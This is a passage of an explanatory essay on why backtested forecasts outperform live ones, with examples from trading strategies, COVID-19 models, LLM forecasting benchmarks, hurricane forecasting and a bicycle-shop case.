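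McLean and Pontiff's comparison is a poor test for look-ahead leakage because they calculated the returns for all three periods from databases that change over time. If a predictor relied on company accounts that were later corrected, the leak would raise its returns in every period, so it would not cause a fall. The later periods are also backtests, although the original study had fixed the rule before those months began, so nobody could have designed it around them.

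*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell et al., 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading strategies, which users had written and backtested on the online platform Quantopian, with at least six months of later data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The gap between backtested and later performance was larger for strategies whose writers had run more backtests. This points to selection among backtests, because competition from other traders would not depend on how many the writer had run.

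The 2.5% figure understates how useful backtests are. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard deviation of about 1.4 from luck alone. If the strategies' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing them exactly would explain only 11% of the variation in the six-month results.

Performance can drop more in live use for commercial strategies than for academic ones. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that investment banks developed and promoted, in which the median Sharpe ratio was 73% lower in live use than in the backtest. Banks have an incentive to launch the strategies with the best backtests, so selection probably explains much of the drop, but we can't separate its effect from those of leakage and competition using this figure alone.

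### An epidemic model designed after the epidemic

Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, asked how well a forecaster could have predicted COVID-19 cases without COVID-19 training data. They trained neural networks on past outbreaks of other respiratory diseases, simulated outbreaks, or both, and forecast weekly cases in US states one to four weeks ahead. Some versions forecast total cases, while others forecast each variant of the virus separately and added up the results.

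One study compared eight retrospective models with an ensemble of the forecasts many teams had submitted live during the pandemic. It divided each weighted interval score by that of a no-change forecast, so a result below 1 is an improvement. The live ensemble scored 0.81 between July 2020 and December 2021, and four of the retrospective models beat it. All eight beat the no-change forecast, whereas only 7 of 22 models had beaten it live.

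Osthus and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because the live teams used the data available on the day, while the retrospective models used finalised case counts. McDonald and colleagues found that finalised data could make COVID-19 forecasts look up to 10% better. With a bias of that size, a retrospective score of 0.75 would correspond to about 0.83 in real time, which is worse than the ensemble. Two of the four winning models also used counts by variant, which became available too late to run those models live.

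Their remaining caveat is that researchers developed the simulator, and the method for turning its output into reported cases, after the COVID-19 pandemic. None of the training data came from the pandemic, but the researchers' knowledge of it may have influenced what a simulated outbreak looks like. This would be developer hindsight, the use of knowledge about later events in designing a model, which can happen even when all its training data predates the forecast origin.

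Osthus and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish simulated outbreaks from real outbreaks of other diseases, then gave it COVID-19 data. It classified over 90% of the COVID-19 examples as more likely to be simulated than real. The researchers conclude that simulated data helped because they resembled COVID-19 more than the older outbreaks did. But the people who designed the simulator remembered COVID-19, so this resemblance could be expected. A team working in early 2020 might have built a simulator whose outbreaks looked more like influenza.

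Hindsight may not explain the whole result. For example, forecasting each variant separately follows a method that had already worked for influenza. But nobody can measure how much hindsight contributed, because nobody can now design the simulator without knowing about COVID-19. The Economist (2015) gives a cruder example from finance, a strategy that avoids bank shares in 2007 and 2008. According to the article, Campbell Harvey, a finance professor, thinks the only true test is to wait and see whether a strategy works in future.

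Developer hindsight distorts comparisons most when a backtested model is compared with live forecasts. The teams behind the ensemble chose their methods before they had heard of the Omicron variant, whereas developers of a backtested model can draw on everything researchers have learnt since. Freezing the simulator and the networks now and submitting their forecasts during the next outbreak would make the comparison fair.

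### Language models on past and open questions

*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison for language models. It tests systems that search the web and then forecast which shares in an industry will do best, whether a share or market will rise after an event, and what figures a company will report. It divides the questions into three groups: those from before the model's training cutoff, those from after the cutoff that had already resolved, and those still open when the model answered.

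Models scored higher on questions from before the cutoff than on resolved questions from after it in 25 of 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three tasks and three countries' markets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to memorised outcomes. Memory leakage probably explains much of the gap, but all 27 comparisons use roughly the same two periods (before June 2024 and after July 2025), so a difference in difficulty between the periods could affect many of the results at once.

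They then compared resolved questions from after the cutoff with open ones, using one-week periods in the US market. With ordinary search, scores on the two sets differed by an average of 0.120 on a scale where 1 is best. Restricting search to pages dated before the forecast origin reduced the difference to 0.062, and adding a language model that screened each page for later information reduced it to 0.029. The table shows how much higher the backtest scored than the live test when the models forecast reactions to events.

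| Model | Ordinary search | Date control | Date control and screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.066 | 0.068 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.108 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.231 | 0.188 | 0.008 |

The reduction in the gap from 0.120 to 0.029 is stronger evidence than the small gap that remains. All three search settings used the same weeks, so the reduction must come mostly from the search controls. The remaining gap also depends on whether the live week was easier or harder to forecast than the backtest week, and a single week in one country can't settle that. Liu and colleagues say that a controlled backtest does not replace live evaluation.

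The table also shows that backtests can mislead anyone ranking models. Under the strictest controls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.593 live on this task and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.581, a difference of 0.012. With ordinary search, the backtest overstated Claude's performance by 0.165 more than GPT's, many times the live difference. With both controls, the backtest ranked the two models in the same order as the live test, both on this task and on company figures.

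*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* found that leakage raised models' scores but mostly preserved their ranking. Five models answered 61 past questions from FutureX, both with unrestricted web search and with a filter that withheld later information. Unrestricted search gave scores of 48 to 69 out of 100, and the filter lowered them by 25 to 37 points. Only GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, which were next to each other in the ranking, changed places. The paper also reports that filtered scores on past questions correlate strongly with scores on the live FutureX leaderboard, where the researchers' own system, developed using the filter, had the best average rank over four consecutive weeks.

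A high correlation between models' backtest and live rankings is weak evidence that the backtest is free of leakage. If the best forecasters are also the best at finding leaked answers, a badly contaminated backtest can rank models in nearly the right order while making all of them look far more accurate than they are.

A benchmark without leakage can also rank models differently than real-world questions do. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), models forecast events in a simulated world, where nobody has published the outcome. Across 30 models, its ranking correlated at only 0.43 with the ranking on ForecastBench's real-world questions. It correlated slightly more, at 0.48, with a general index of AI capability, so the simulation may measure general ability as much as skill at forecasting real events.

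Like the COVID-19 study, comparisons with prediction markets set backtested forecasts against live ones. Wang and colleagues found that their three best systems slightly outperformed Polymarket's prices in a backtest on 54 questions. The careful screening makes a large leak unlikely, but the lead is too small to show that the systems would beat the market live.

### Hurricane forecasts in backtests and in season

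*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more encouraging example. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, Google DeepMind's model of the path, strength and size of tropical storms, which the developers backtested carefully and then put into use. They made all their design choices using storms from 2022, froze them, and tested the model on later years. For each test year they retrained it on data up to the end of the year before. Because its forecasts arrive about six and a half hours after the observations they start from, the backtest used the previous run, adjusted to the storm's latest position and strength.

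The model has run live since June 2025. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its storm path forecasts beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones at nearly every lead time, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) from the Miami television station Local 10. The station's hurricane specialist, Michael Lowry, gives the model's record up to 6 September 2026 in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

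| | Backtest, 2023–2024 | Live, 2026 season to 6 September |
|---|---|---|
| Storm path, five days ahead | Average error of 230 km, against 370 km for the European ensemble (38% lower) | Error up to 30% lower than the National Hurricane Center's |
| Storm strength | Error 3.75 knots lower than the specialised US model HAFS, three days ahead | About level with the National Hurricane Center |

The model's large advantage on storm paths carried over from the backtest to live forecasts, as did its more modest result on strength. In the backtest, it forecast strength better than a standard combination of other models at short lead times and worse at long ones. In 2026, a different combination, which corrects its members' recent biases, has forecast strength best.

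The two columns don't show exactly how much skill the model lost, because they compare it with different forecasts. The 2026 figures leave out the European ensemble. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) notes that this ensemble also changed during the backtest, when an upgrade in June 2023 halved its grid spacing from 18 to 9 km. The National Hurricane Center's forecasters have begun to use WeatherNext Cyclones as guidance, so their official forecast now contains some of its skill. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports a later version of the model that went into operation in October and an increase from 50 to 1,000 simulated scenarios per storm. Because the system is still changing, the 2026 season doesn't test the exact model used in the backtest.

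Live use also revealed a weakness that average error does not measure. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the lowest path errors overall, but its successive forecasts jumped about before settling on an eastward shift. The official forecast moved east gradually. Officials who order evacuations may prefer a steady forecast even if it is slightly less accurate. A backtest could measure steadiness if the tester scored how much each forecast differs from the last.

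The European Centre's AI model badly underestimated the strength of storms in 2025. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction that, Local 10 reports, cut the error to a third in backtests on that year's storms. It has not yet been tested on live forecasts. The developers already knew how the model had failed in 2025 when they designed the correction, so a new season will be a stricter test.

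### Telling a leak from a changed world

Suppose the shop's model had an RMSE of 28 bicycles in its 2025 backtest, but its live forecasts for the first half of 2026 have an RMSE of 45. The owner can investigate by rerunning the backtest in July 2026 with the same forecast origins as the live forecasts.

If the new backtest gives an RMSE of 29 for those six months, changed conditions can't explain the difference from the live result, because both sets of forecasts cover the same months. The backtest must have used information that the live run lacked, such as corrected sales figures or a feature computed from later months. The owner can find the leak by comparing the inputs for each date, if the live system saved them, as *EnergyBench* does. The rerun has to use the original settings and the original version of any pretrained model, because a newer version may have been trained on data about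 those months.

If the new backtest reproduces the live forecasts, ordinary data leakage is not the cause. The remaining explanations are bad luck, overfitting, developer hindsight and a change in the market. A simple benchmark, such as repeating the previous year's figure for the same month, helps to separate them. If the benchmark's RMSE was 50 in 2025 and is 80 in 2026, the months have become harder to forecast. If it is still 50, the model probably suited 2025 too well, either by luck or because the owner designed it knowing how that year had gone. The relationship the model relied on may also have changed without affecting the benchmark.

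The timing of the errors can also help identify their cause. Overfitting and hindsight make live forecasts less accurate than the backtest from the start, whereas a change in the world, such as a rival shop opening, makes them less accurate from a particular date. Returns on published trading rules show both patterns, falling when the original sample ends and again after publication. With only six live forecasts, though, the owner couldn't reliably date a change, and a few unusual months could produce the whole gap between backtest and live results.

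A backtest with a leak can have the same score as the live forecasts. For example, a leak might lower the backtest RMSE from 40 to 28, while the live months are easy enough for the forecasts to reach 28 without a leak. Rerunning the backtest on the live dates would expose the leak, because it would give an RMSE well below 28.
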